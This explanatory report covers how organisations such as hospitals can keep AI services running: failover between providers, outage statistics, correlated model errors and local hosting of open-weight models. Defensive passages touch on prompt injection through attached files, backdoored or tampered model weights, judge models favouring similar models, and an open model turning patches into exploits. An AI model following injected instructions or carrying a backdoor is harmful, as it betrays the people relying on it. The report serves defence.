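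A pinned name gives the customer a date to plan for in an ordinary retirement, but it doesn't oblige the provider to keep the model running. It also doesn't protect against a sudden withdrawal such as the government order against Fable 5.

Pinning restores some of the warning that customers lose when everyone updates at once, but only if some application makers switch early in the notice period. If they all wait until the last week, they will encounter any fault at the same time, with little time left before the provider withdraws the old version.

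## Does a second provider protect against the first one's failure?

A second provider can prevent most of the downtime that comes from relying on one, if switching works and the two rarely fail at the same time. If each is down 0.5% of the time, a customer who can use either has no working model for between 13 minutes and a few hours a year, instead of about 44 hours. A second provider helps less against wrong answers, because the customer gets no error message as a signal to switch, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

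### How failover works

Failover means switching automatically to a substitute when the main service fails. For example, a note-taking application might normally use Claude and keep an OpenAI model in reserve. Its software first has to detect that Claude has failed, and because status pages lag, it needs to count errors itself.

A simple rule is to switch providers after three failed requests in a row. If half of all requests fail, the application will switch after 14 requests on average. If only 10% fail, it will take about 1,110 requests, which is more than a day's work at a hospital that produces 1,000 notes a day. A rule based on the share of failures among the last 100 requests would catch a partial outage much sooner. Some errors are the customer's fault, such as an expired key, so the application should alert an engineer as well as switch.

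Switching requires an account with the other provider, a valid key, a contract that covers patient data and a high enough usage limit. The limit is easy to overlook because one that is ample for occasional tests may be far too low for a whole day's notes. OpenAI had a similar capacity problem in its own systems on 19 July 2026. According to OpenAI, one copy of a database became unavailable during maintenance, and the remaining capacity in the region could not handle the full load. Automated failover moved too little traffic, so engineers had to reroute the rest by hand (ilert, 2026).

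Agents need extra care because they take actions as well as write text. If an agent sent a prescription to a pharmacy just before the connection dropped, a second model that repeated the task might send it again. The usual protection is to give each action a unique number so that the pharmacy's system ignores a repeat.

The application also has to translate the request, because the two companies' APIs arrange system prompts, settings and tools differently (a tool is a function the model can call, such as one that looks up a patient's current medicines). Software can convert the format, but it can't predict how another model will respond to the wording. A prompt that keeps Claude's notes short might make an OpenAI model leave out too much, so the application maker needs a separately tested prompt for each model.

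Long tasks are harder to move to a second provider because providers generally don't release a model's full reasoning in a form that another company's model can read. The replacement model therefore starts with little record of why the agent made its earlier choices. Claude Code had a similar problem when a bug deleted its old reasoning.

Before a note enters the hospital's records, the application can check that it has every required section and that the record system can read it. Checking the medical content requires a doctor, so the application maker has to do most of that checking in advance. Testing the backup as thoroughly as the main model roughly doubles the work.

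A cheaper safeguard is to send the backup a small share of ordinary work every day. For the hospital, 5% would be 50 notes, enough to reveal an expired key or a rejected setting the same morning, but not a small decline in quality.

Finally, the application has to switch back, and switching too early can cause a second interruption. An application that returned as soon as service resumed would have had problems again after OpenAI's login failure of 25 July and Anthropic's of 13 November. It is safer to move a tenth of the requests back, wait a few hours and then move the rest.

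*ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) suggests testing the backup by temporarily removing the main model from a workflow. Staff should then be able to finish the same task without asking for new access, rebuilding prompts or waiting for an engineer.

Organisations that haven't prepared can take months to switch providers. By mid-June, three and a half months after its break with Anthropic, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models. It promised to "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", Fortune (2026) reported.

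### The arithmetic of two providers

Suppose that two providers are each down 0.5% of the time, close to what Anthropic reported for its API in August. A customer who relied on either one alone would lose

0.005 × 8,760 hours ≈ 44 hours a year

If the providers fail independently, the chance that both are down at a given moment is the product of the two probabilities, which gives

0.005 × 0.005 × 8,760 hours ≈ 0.22 hours, or about 13 minutes a year

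Engineers often allow for shared causes with the beta-factor model, which comes from safety studies of nuclear power stations. It assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures, called β (beta), has a cause that stops both components together, and that the rest are independent. If each provider is down for a share q of the time, both are down for

βq + [(1 − β)q]²

If we assume for illustration that β is 5%, both providers are down at the same time for about 143 minutes a year, about 131 from shared causes and 12 from coincidence.

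| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both providers down, per year | Downtime that the second provider removes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13 minutes | 99.5% |
| 1% | 39 minutes | 98.5% |
| 5% | 143 minutes | 94.5% |
| 20% | 8.9 hours | 80% |

Shared causes soon account for most of the total, so a customer gains more from a backup that has little in common with the main provider than from one with slightly better uptime. Adding a third provider would save at most 12 of the 143 minutes if the shared causes stopped all three.

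The second provider still removes most of the downtime even when a fifth of failures are shared. When 5% are shared, many customers would probably lose more time to failed switches than to joint outages. If failover doesn't work during a tenth of the main provider's downtime, that adds about four hours a year to the 143 minutes of joint outages.

### When the gateway fails

Many application makers use a gateway to switch between providers. The gateway holds the keys for both providers, translates each request and sends it to whichever provider is working. If the gateway fails, the application can reach neither provider, even if both are running normally.

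A gateway with 99.9% availability is down for about 8.8 hours a year, more than three times as long as the 143 minutes in the example. The customer would lose about 11 hours a year in total. That is still only a quarter of the loss with a single provider, but the gateway would cause most of it.

The application maker can reduce the risk by keeping a direct connection to one provider, with its own key, for use when the gateway doesn't respond. It could also run the gateway on its own machines. This would end its dependence on a gateway company, but a faulty update to the gateway software could still cut off access to both providers.

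A gateway also keeps both providers' keys in one place. The malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 were built to steal such secrets. A thief with both keys could use up the customer's limits at both providers, leaving the customer without the main model or its backup.

### Have providers failed together?

How much a second provider helps depends on how often the two fail at the same time. Chu and colleagues found no correlation between different companies' outages up to August 2024 and concluded that customers could use one company's service as a backup for another's.

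Their counts support this better for the APIs than for the chatbots. OpenAI's API had an outage on one of the 25 days when Anthropic's did, or 4%, compared with about 7% of all days in its record. ChatGPT had an outage on seven of Claude's 29 outage days, or 24%, compared with 11% of all days. If the chatbots failed independently, one would expect about three shared days, or four or five if outages occurred only on weekdays. Seven is rather high but could be due to chance, and two outages on the same day may not overlap.

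Some failures did overlap. In June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity were all down on the same morning, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). Perplexity attributed its outage on its site to a surge in requests, perhaps from people who had just found the other two unavailable.

The companies' infrastructure has also changed since the study. Chu and colleagues note that OpenAI then relied on Microsoft's cloud and Anthropic on Google's. Anthropic now also rents computers from SpaceXAI, which makes the competing Grok models.

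### The outages of 3 September 2026

Claude, Grok and ChatGPT began to fail within 80 minutes of one another on 3 September 2026. Walker wrote that morning, in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026), that outages are common but it is unusual for all three to go down at once. The timeline below combines the companies' statements to WIRED with copies of their status updates in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) and Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

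| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:23 | Errors rise for several Claude models |
| 13:30 | Grok fails on the web, in its apps and through its API |
| 13:41 | Anthropic reports that it has found the cause |
| 14:43 | A routing error makes ChatGPT and Codex unavailable to some users |
| 14:58 | OpenAI opens an incident on its status page |
| 15:17 | OpenAI has a fix in place, according to its spokesperson |
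| 15:25 | Anthropic reports that only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are still affected |
| 15:50 | OpenAI's status page reports a mitigation |
| 16:16 | Claude's errors end |
| 16:55 | OpenAI closes its incident |
| 17:05 | SpaceXAI closes its incident |

Ticong calculated that all three were affected at once for 93 minutes, from 14:43 to 16:16, counting ChatGPT as down until OpenAI formally closed its incident. If the fix at 15:17 worked for everyone, the overlap was only 34 minutes. Later entries on OpenAI's status page, which Xinhua describes as a further period of errors, suggest that the overlap may have lasted longer.

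People who switched between chatbots probably fared worse than applications that used the APIs. Anthropic's and SpaceXAI's APIs both failed, but accounts of OpenAI's incident mention ChatGPT and Codex, not the API. An application that switched from Claude to OpenAI's API may therefore have kept working, but one that switched to Grok would have hit another outage.

Switching to a smaller Claude model might also have worked. Sonnet kept running while Opus returned errors, according to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026). However, WIRED noted that Sonnet 5 seemed to have brief trouble shortly after 16:00.

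### Did the three outages share a cause?

SpaceXAI included its "impacted compute partners" in its apology for the outage at its Memphis data centre but did not identify them or the underlying fault, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Anthropic mentioned only an "infrastructure issue", not an outside supplier, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

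Anthropic is one of those compute partners. In May 2026 it agreed to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis that holds the equivalent of about 276,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity there and at Colossus 2, according to a SpaceX stock-market filing quoted by Willison (2026). Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

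A failure in Memphis could therefore have taken away computers that Claude was using. The start times, only seven minutes apart, fit this explanation, as do the "overloaded" errors mentioned in IsDown's automated summary, since losing machines would leave too few to handle the traffic. But Claude's errors began before Grok's recorded outage and ended 49 minutes before it did. Status pages aren't precise enough for the seven-minute difference to be conclusive, and Anthropic could have recovered early by moving work elsewhere. A shared cause for Claude and Grok is plausible but unconfirmed.

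ChatGPT's failure is harder to connect to Memphis. The AI Downside suggests that users who couldn't reach Claude or Grok may have moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The delay of more than an hour fits that explanation, and Perplexity's trouble in June 2024 is a precedent. However, OpenAI blamed a routing error, not a shortage of capacity. Both the error and an influx of users could have contributed. A routing error can send too many requests to too few machines, as happened at OpenAI on 14 July, and extra users would make that worse.

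ChatGPT's part could also plausibly be a coincidence. If ChatGPT has 22 two-hour outages a year, all within an eight-hour working day on weekdays, the chance that one of them overlaps with a given three-hour outage at another provider during those hours is about 5%. Anthropic has had enough long outages that one should overlap with a ChatGPT outage now and then by chance.

A fault at a large shared supplier looks less likely, because Cloudflare, AWS and Microsoft Azure reported no outages that day, according to WIRED. Some users also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google recorded no incident. The companies' statements and the press reports do not establish a common cause for the three outages. OpenAI gave reporters a short statement and later added a write-up to its incident page.

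Even if the cascade hypothesis is wrong about that morning, automatic failover could produce the same effect. A backup that works for one customer may fail when thousands switch to it at once. If load roughly tracks Menlo's shares of enterprise spending (55% for Anthropic and 31% for OpenAI), moving a fifth of Anthropic's business to OpenAI would raise the load on OpenAI's API by about a third within minutes.

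### Suppliers behind the providers

Two well-documented outages in late 2025 reached AI services through a shared supplier. In the first, on 20 October, a fault in AWS's Northern Virginia region left DynamoDB, a database service that many other systems use, without a valid internet address. The disruption lasted more than 14 hours. It took down Perplexity, whose chief executive blamed AWS.

Perplexity offers models from several companies, but users couldn't reach any of them through Perplexity while the service itself was down. A hospital's note-taking application could fail in the same way if it used two model providers but ran its own software in a single AWS region.

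The fault that blocked OpenAI's websites on 18 November 2025 was at Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites. Cloudflare had changed the permissions on a database, which doubled the size of a file it uses to recognise automated visitors. The file then exceeded a fixed limit in the software that read it, and the software crashed. The failure began at about 11:20 UTC, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. It also disrupted Claude's website, so people who switched from ChatGPT to Claude might have found both blocked. Software that used OpenAI's API was again less affected than people using a browser.

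Customers can ask providers which clouds, data centres and networking companies they use, but the answers may soon be out of date. Anthropic signed its Memphis agreement in May and had errors during a Memphis outage less than four months later. An application maker that chose Grok in April as a backup for Claude, because the two companies were unrelated, would have had to notice the new agreement and reconsider.

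Buying the same model from two providers is a partial alternative. An application maker could use Claude through Anthropic's API and keep AWS's version in reserve. It would need to adapt fewer prompts, and AWS's separate serving stack might keep working when Anthropic's logins failed. But faulty weights would affect both versions, and Anthropic can withdraw a model from both, as it did with Fable 5 in June. A model from another company would have remained available then, unless the government had restricted that company too.

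### Can one model check another?

A customer might also use a second model to catch wrong answers, by giving both models the same task and sending disagreements to a person. This works best if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, models that picked among the wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

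In one study, models from the same company made especially similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across different companies and designs. A hospital that uses two leading models to check each other would therefore catch fewer errors than if their mistakes were independent. The models in the study are now old, and the newest models' errors may be more or less correlated.

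The 60% figure is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 four-option questions and each gets 100 wrong. In the table, the related models are both wrong on 50 questions, a number invented for this example, and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those.

| | Independent mistakes | Related mistakes |
|---|---|---|
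| Both models wrong | 10 | 50 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 3 | 30 |
| Questions on which they disagree | 187 | 120 |
| Main model's mistakes among those disagreements | 97 | 70 |

If the two models' mistakes are related, comparing their answers misses 30 of the main model's 100 errors instead of three. The comparison is still useful, because a person who reviews the 120 answers on which the models disagree will find the other 70 errors. But the hospital shouldn't treat the remaining 880 answers as safe because two companies' models agree on them.

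Asking one model to grade another's work has a related problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable. A backup model from another company may therefore pass an automated review partly because it makes similar mistakes to the model reviewing it.

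Multiple-choice tests are only a rough guide to clinical notes, where two correct answers can be worded differently. A hospital could instead compare the specific facts that each model extracts from a consultation, such as allergies, medicines and doses. It would also need to measure how often both models omit the same facts in its own cases, by having doctors check a sample of notes on which the models agree.

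## Is it safer to host a model locally?

Hosting a model locally protects an organisation from a provider's outages, bad updates and withdrawals, but makes the organisation responsible for keeping the model running and secure. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, can run on a single server but are about three to seven months behind the best closed ones. A hospital, for example, would probably spend more on staff to run the model than on the server. Local hosting is safer only if the staff install security fixes promptly, and a local backup helps only if they test it.

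### Who can still stop or change a local model?

A hospital can download an open-weight model and run it on its own hardware. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan since 14 September 2026. It uses one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, inside a hospital network that is closed to outside AI services. The model is Kimi K2.6, a model with about a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot can't switch off or alter the hospital's copy, even if a government orders it to.

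The hospital still depends on outsiders for the next version. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. A government could also forbid organisations to use certain open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

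An organisation can instead run the same weights on machines rented from a cloud company. It chooses the model version and the inference software, but the cloud company can still have an outage or close the account. *Thomson* (2026) describes one company's system of this kind. By the company's own count, the system had answered more than 40 million requests since April with a success rate above 99.9%, which is similar to the availability that providers report for hosted APIs. Running the open-weight model GLM-5.2 this way cost the company 19.7% less than buying access from hosting companies.

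A closed model can also run on a customer's own systems, as Claude did at the Pentagon, where Anthropic could not alter it or shut it down. The customer still needs the provider for every new version, and its licence may expire.

| Arrangement | Outsiders who can stop it | Outsiders who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Provider, its suppliers or a government | Provider |
| Open weights on rented machines | Cloud company or a government | Cloud company, but normally only the hardware and network |
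| Closed model at the customer's site | Provider, if the licence allows it | None, until the customer installs a new version |
| Open weights on the customer's hardware | A government, by banning its use | None, until the customer installs a new version |

### What goes wrong when people run models themselves

*Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 705 failures reported by people running or adapting open-weight models. The study began with all 5,302 issues users had posted on the official GitHub pages of the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen model families before 23 April 2025. A keyword search reduced these to 2,176, and two rounds of reading left 705 confirmed failures. Two researchers labelled each failure independently and nearly always agreed.

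| What users saw | Share | Main cause | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 61% | Incompatible software or hardware, or too little memory | 45% |
| Wrong or poor output | 34% | Wrong settings or incorrect use | 26% |
| Model froze | 3% | Bugs in the model's code or text processing | 14% |
| Model ran too slowly | 2% | Damaged files or problems with numerical precision | 12% |
| | | Unknown | 3% |

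Incompatibility between pieces of software was the most common cause of crashes, accounting for about a third of them. Running a model takes many separate programs, and having the wrong version of one can stop the rest from working.

Wrong output should worry a hospital more, because the model keeps running. Mismatched software and wrong settings caused more than half of these failures. In one example, an updated tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, no longer worked correctly with the inference engine, so the answers were malformed. A local operator can therefore make its model's output worse without changing the weights, as providers have done.

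These figures show what kinds of failure users reported, but they can't give a failure rate because nobody knows how many people ran the same models without trouble, or for how many hours. The totals also depend on how many people use each model and report problems, so the 449 failures from Qwen's pages and 86 from DeepSeek's don't mean that Qwen is five times less reliable. Many crashes happened during installation, before anyone depended on the model, and 150 of the 705 failures happened while users were training a model further, which a hospital with a simple backup may never do. The finding that 61% of reports were crashes therefore doesn't show whether a local model would be down more often than a hosted one.

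There is still little evidence from hospitals in daily operation. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot at University Hospital Bonn in July 2025, in which 22 radiologists used a local copy of DeepSeek-R1 for a week. They gave its stability a median score of ten out of ten. But a service with 99.5% availability is down for only about 50 minutes in an average week, so one good week can't show whether the local server was more reliable than a provider.

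### How far behind are open-weight models?

The answer depends on what one measures. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) matches each leading open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

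Open-weight models are further behind closed models in cybersecurity than in general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in that field, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates that result to 16 October 2026 and puts the average gap in general ability at four months as of May.

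Public tests may also overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months when the questions were public and eight to ten months when they were private. One possible reason is that some models were trained on the public questions or similar ones.

A gap of this size matters less for a backup than for a main model. A hospital satisfied with a leading hosted model in the spring could get roughly the same general ability from a downloaded model in the winter. Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 480 out of 500 on the 2026 Japanese medical licensing examination, 13 points below the top hosted models on a public leaderboard.

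The software around a model can make a bigger difference than those 13 points. Enda and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6 180 questions about hospital manuals, fees and guidelines. It answered 81.3% correctly when the software gave it the results of one fixed search, and 97.2% when it could search the documents itself. The development team wrote the questions, so other hospitals may see a smaller improvement. Neither test measured how well the model writes notes about real patients.

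### The size and cost of a hospital's backup

Suppose that a hospital producing 1,000 notes a day wants a local model to draft them whenever its provider fails. A fifth of the notes fall in the busiest hour, and the model generates 2,000 tokens for each one, including its reasoning. The server then has to produce

200 × 2,000 / 3,600 ≈ 111 tokens a second

The Hokkaido server produced 908 tokens a second with 16 requests running at once, so the notes would use about an eighth of its capacity. Those tests used prompts of at most 1,024 tokens. The transcript of a long consultation would slow the server down, but it has ample spare capacity for that.

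A much cheaper machine might also be enough. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) lists a $2,000 graphics card that runs Qwen3-30B, a model with 30 billion weights, at 180 tokens a second. Notes would sometimes have to queue, and a model of that size would probably make more mistakes. *Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026) reports that ordinary processors can run a model of about the same size without a graphics card. They are too slow for live conversation, but notes don't have to be ready immediately.

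The table gives a rough annual budget for the large server.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Server | $400,000, replaced after four years | $100,000 |
| Electricity | 4.7 kilowatts all year at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour | $6,100 |
| Staff | One full-time engineer | $150,000 |
| Total | | $256,100 |

The costs of the server and the engineer are guesses. Enda and colleagues measured the eight chips drawing 2.3 kilowatts under load, and the table doubles this to allow for cooling and the rest of the machine. The electricity price comes from Pan and colleagues, whose cost model leaves out staff and maintenance.

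Local hosting looks much cheaper than it is when staff are left out. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) estimates that two full-time staff at €135,000 each account for 60% of the cost of running AI agents in a large organisation, and the model's computing for 7%. Those staff supervise agents and don't maintain servers, but their salaries are a useful guide to what an engineer would cost. Covering a single post around the clock takes about five people, so a hospital without an IT night shift would have to pay far more or accept slow repairs.

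If the local model wrote all of the hospital's 365,000 notes a year, each would cost about $0.70. If it wrote notes only while the provider was down, 0.5% of the time, it would write about 1,800 a year at roughly $140 each. Having doctors type those notes would be cheaper. Light use also raises the cost per answer. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) found that the cost per token on the same chip was 17.5 times higher at one request a second than at full load. A large local server therefore makes more sense for an organisation that uses it every day or needs it for work that can't wait.

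Some estimates of the savings from local hosting are too optimistic. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026) compares a $150,000 server with $900,000 a year of cloud use, for a hospital that sends 15 requests a second for 12 hours a day. But it prices the cloud use at the rates for GPT-4o, which costs much more to rent than the small open-weight models the server is designed to run. At GPT-4o's prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, $900,000 buys between 90 and 360 billion tokens. At $0.13 per million, the average price of renting open-weight models in 2026, the same tokens would cost between about $12,000 and $47,000 a year. Renting an open model by the token could thus cost less than buying the server, even before the hospital pays anyone to run the server, so control and privacy are better reasons than savings to host locally.

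### Who fixes the flaws?

A hospital that runs its own copy of a model decides when to update it. It can test a new version for as long as it likes and keep the old one if the new one is worse, so a bad update like the sycophantic GPT-4o can't arrive overnight. An attacker who broke into OpenAI or Anthropic couldn't alter the Hokkaido server's answers, and the server would keep working if the hospital lost its internet connection.

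But Nowak and colleagues warn that running a model on local hardware doesn't by itself make it secure. The hospital also installs a stack of open-source programs around the model, any of which may contain a flaw or a bad setting. At Bonn, the server accepts requests only from the hospital's own network, and the programs that handle patients' text have no route to the internet. Automated tests check these barriers, and a monitor shuts the programs down if a forbidden connection becomes possible. The shutdown protects patients' data, but a false alarm would also stop the service, as the providers' own safeguards have sometimes done.

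The hospital also has to install security fixes quickly, and AI has made delay more dangerous. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. An attacker could try the same with the open-source software around a local model. The number of fixes is growing too. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a rush of critical flaws made public in October 2026, which people called "Black October". A provider has a security team to handle such a rush, but a hospital may have nobody to install the fixes if its only AI engineer is on holiday.

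A closed network keeps most outsiders away from the server, but attacks can still come in through ordinary work. Enda and colleagues acknowledge that their model might follow instructions hidden in a file that a member of staff attaches. To limit the damage, they let the model change only that person's workspace and the shared folders the person can edit. A closed network also slows updates, because someone has to bring each fix in from outside.

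A provider that hosts a model can correct it for every customer at once. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals use a model whose software has a dangerous flaw. If a provider hosts the model and repairs the flaw within a day, the hospitals are exposed for at most 1,000 hospital-days. If each hospital runs its own copy and they install the fix at an even pace over 60 days, the total is about 30,000. When the update itself is faulty, the same delay helps, because hospitals that update later can learn from those that updated first. The safest policy for a local operator is to install security fixes quickly and new models slowly, which is possible because the two are separate files.

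### Weights that nobody can recall

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that once a developer releases a model's weights, users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall it. A government order like the one that took Fable 5 offline would leave existing copies of Kimi running. This is a large part of the model's appeal to a hospital that depends on it, but it is also a danger to the public, because attackers keep their copies too. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well in simulated cyberattacks as Mythos 5, which the US government had made Anthropic withdraw in June.

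Open models also tend to refuse fewer requests. In a safety group's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This matters little to a hospital that uses a model to draft notes, but it matters more whether an attacker can hijack the model through a document the model reads. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 may resist hijacking better than the other Chinese open models it had evaluated.

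If 1,000 hospitals download the same weights and run them locally, a hidden backdoor or a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards will work at all of them. Attackers can also download the weights and practise on them unnoticed, whereas a provider may spot repeated attempts against its hosted model. The provider can then protect every customer after the first attack. Hospitals that run their own copies learn of an attack elsewhere only if someone tells them.

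Choosing different models removes only part of this shared risk, because many of them run on the same inference engines. Yu and colleagues found that the two leading causes of failure, unsuitable environments and wrong settings, were the same for DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, and together accounted for 58% to 74% of failures in each family. Those failures were accidental, but an attacker who found a flaw in a popular inference engine could use it against hospitals running different models.

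### Tampered downloads

Whether a downloaded model can be trusted depends on the file and where it came from. An attacker who could replace a popular model on a public website might plant a backdoor in it. Some file formats can also carry a program that runs as soon as the model loads. The safetensors format, which many developers now use, avoids this because it stores only the model's weights and a description of them.

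Accidental damage is usually easier to notice than deliberate tampering. Yu and colleagues found 17 failures caused by corrupted files, and 15 of them made the model crash. A careful attacker would make sure the altered file loaded normally.

The basic defence is to compute the file's hash and compare it with the one the developer published. The hospital should get the published hash from somewhere other than the download page, since an attacker who can replace the file may be able to replace the hash beside it. As with a provider's own check, a match doesn't rule out a backdoor introduced during training.

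Compression makes this check harder. Large models often have to be compressed to a lower numerical precision to fit on a hospital's server, as DeepSeek-R1 was at Bonn. If an outsider compresses the model, the file no longer matches the developer's hash, and the hospital has to trust the outsider as well. Yu and colleagues consider compression risky and recommend versions that the developer has tested over home-made ones. The developer's versions are also easier to verify. Once the hospital has a file it trusts, it should keep an offline copy so that it can restore the model without downloading it again.

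### A hosted model with something local behind it

An organisation can use a hosted model for normal work and keep a smaller local model, or a manual procedure, for functions that must continue during an outage. The local model doesn't need to be as reliable as the hosted one. If the provider is down 0.5% of the time and the local server 2% of the time, and their failures are independent, both are down at the same time for about 53 minutes a year.

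The pilot at Bonn gives some guidance on which tasks to leave to the local model. The radiologists could use it for ten kinds of task and reported no critical errors in six, including translating reports and correcting their language, where the model works from an existing text. The results were worst when the model drafted conclusions from a radiologist's findings. Three of the 16 people who tried this reported at least one error that could have harmed a patient if nobody had corrected it. A hospital might divide the work as follows.

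| Function | Normal work | If the provider fails |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a report | Hosted model | Local model |
| Drafting a clinical note | Hosted model | Local model, or the doctor types it |
| Drafting conclusions from a scan | Hosted model | Radiologist |
| Ranking emergency patients | Hosted model advises a nurse | Nurse |

The hospitals in Bonn and Hokkaido have tested the local half of this design, but not the switch from a hosted model. Both built their systems because they could not send patients' data to an outside provider, so the local model is the main one and staff are the backup. At Bonn, the works council agreed to the system on condition that using it stayed voluntary, which should help staff stay used to working without it. Pan and colleagues recommend mixed designs for some businesses, mainly to keep sensitive work local and send extra traffic to the cloud, but leave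 the reliability of these designs to future research.

A test of the full design would have to cover the note-taking application and the login system as well as the model. If the application runs in the cloud, a local model is no use when that cloud fails, so the hospital needs a version of the application on its own machines. The Hokkaido team put the application and the model on the same server. At Bonn, staff sign in through the hospital's central directory, and if that directory failed, they could lose the local model and most other software together.

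As with a second provider, the simplest realistic test is to block the hosted model for an hour on an ordinary working day and record which functions keep working. Doctors can then compare the local model's notes from that hour with their usual ones. The hospital should repeat the test after every large update to either system. It should also run a test with both the hosted model and the local server off, because a single local server can fail too, and staff would then have only the manual procedure.
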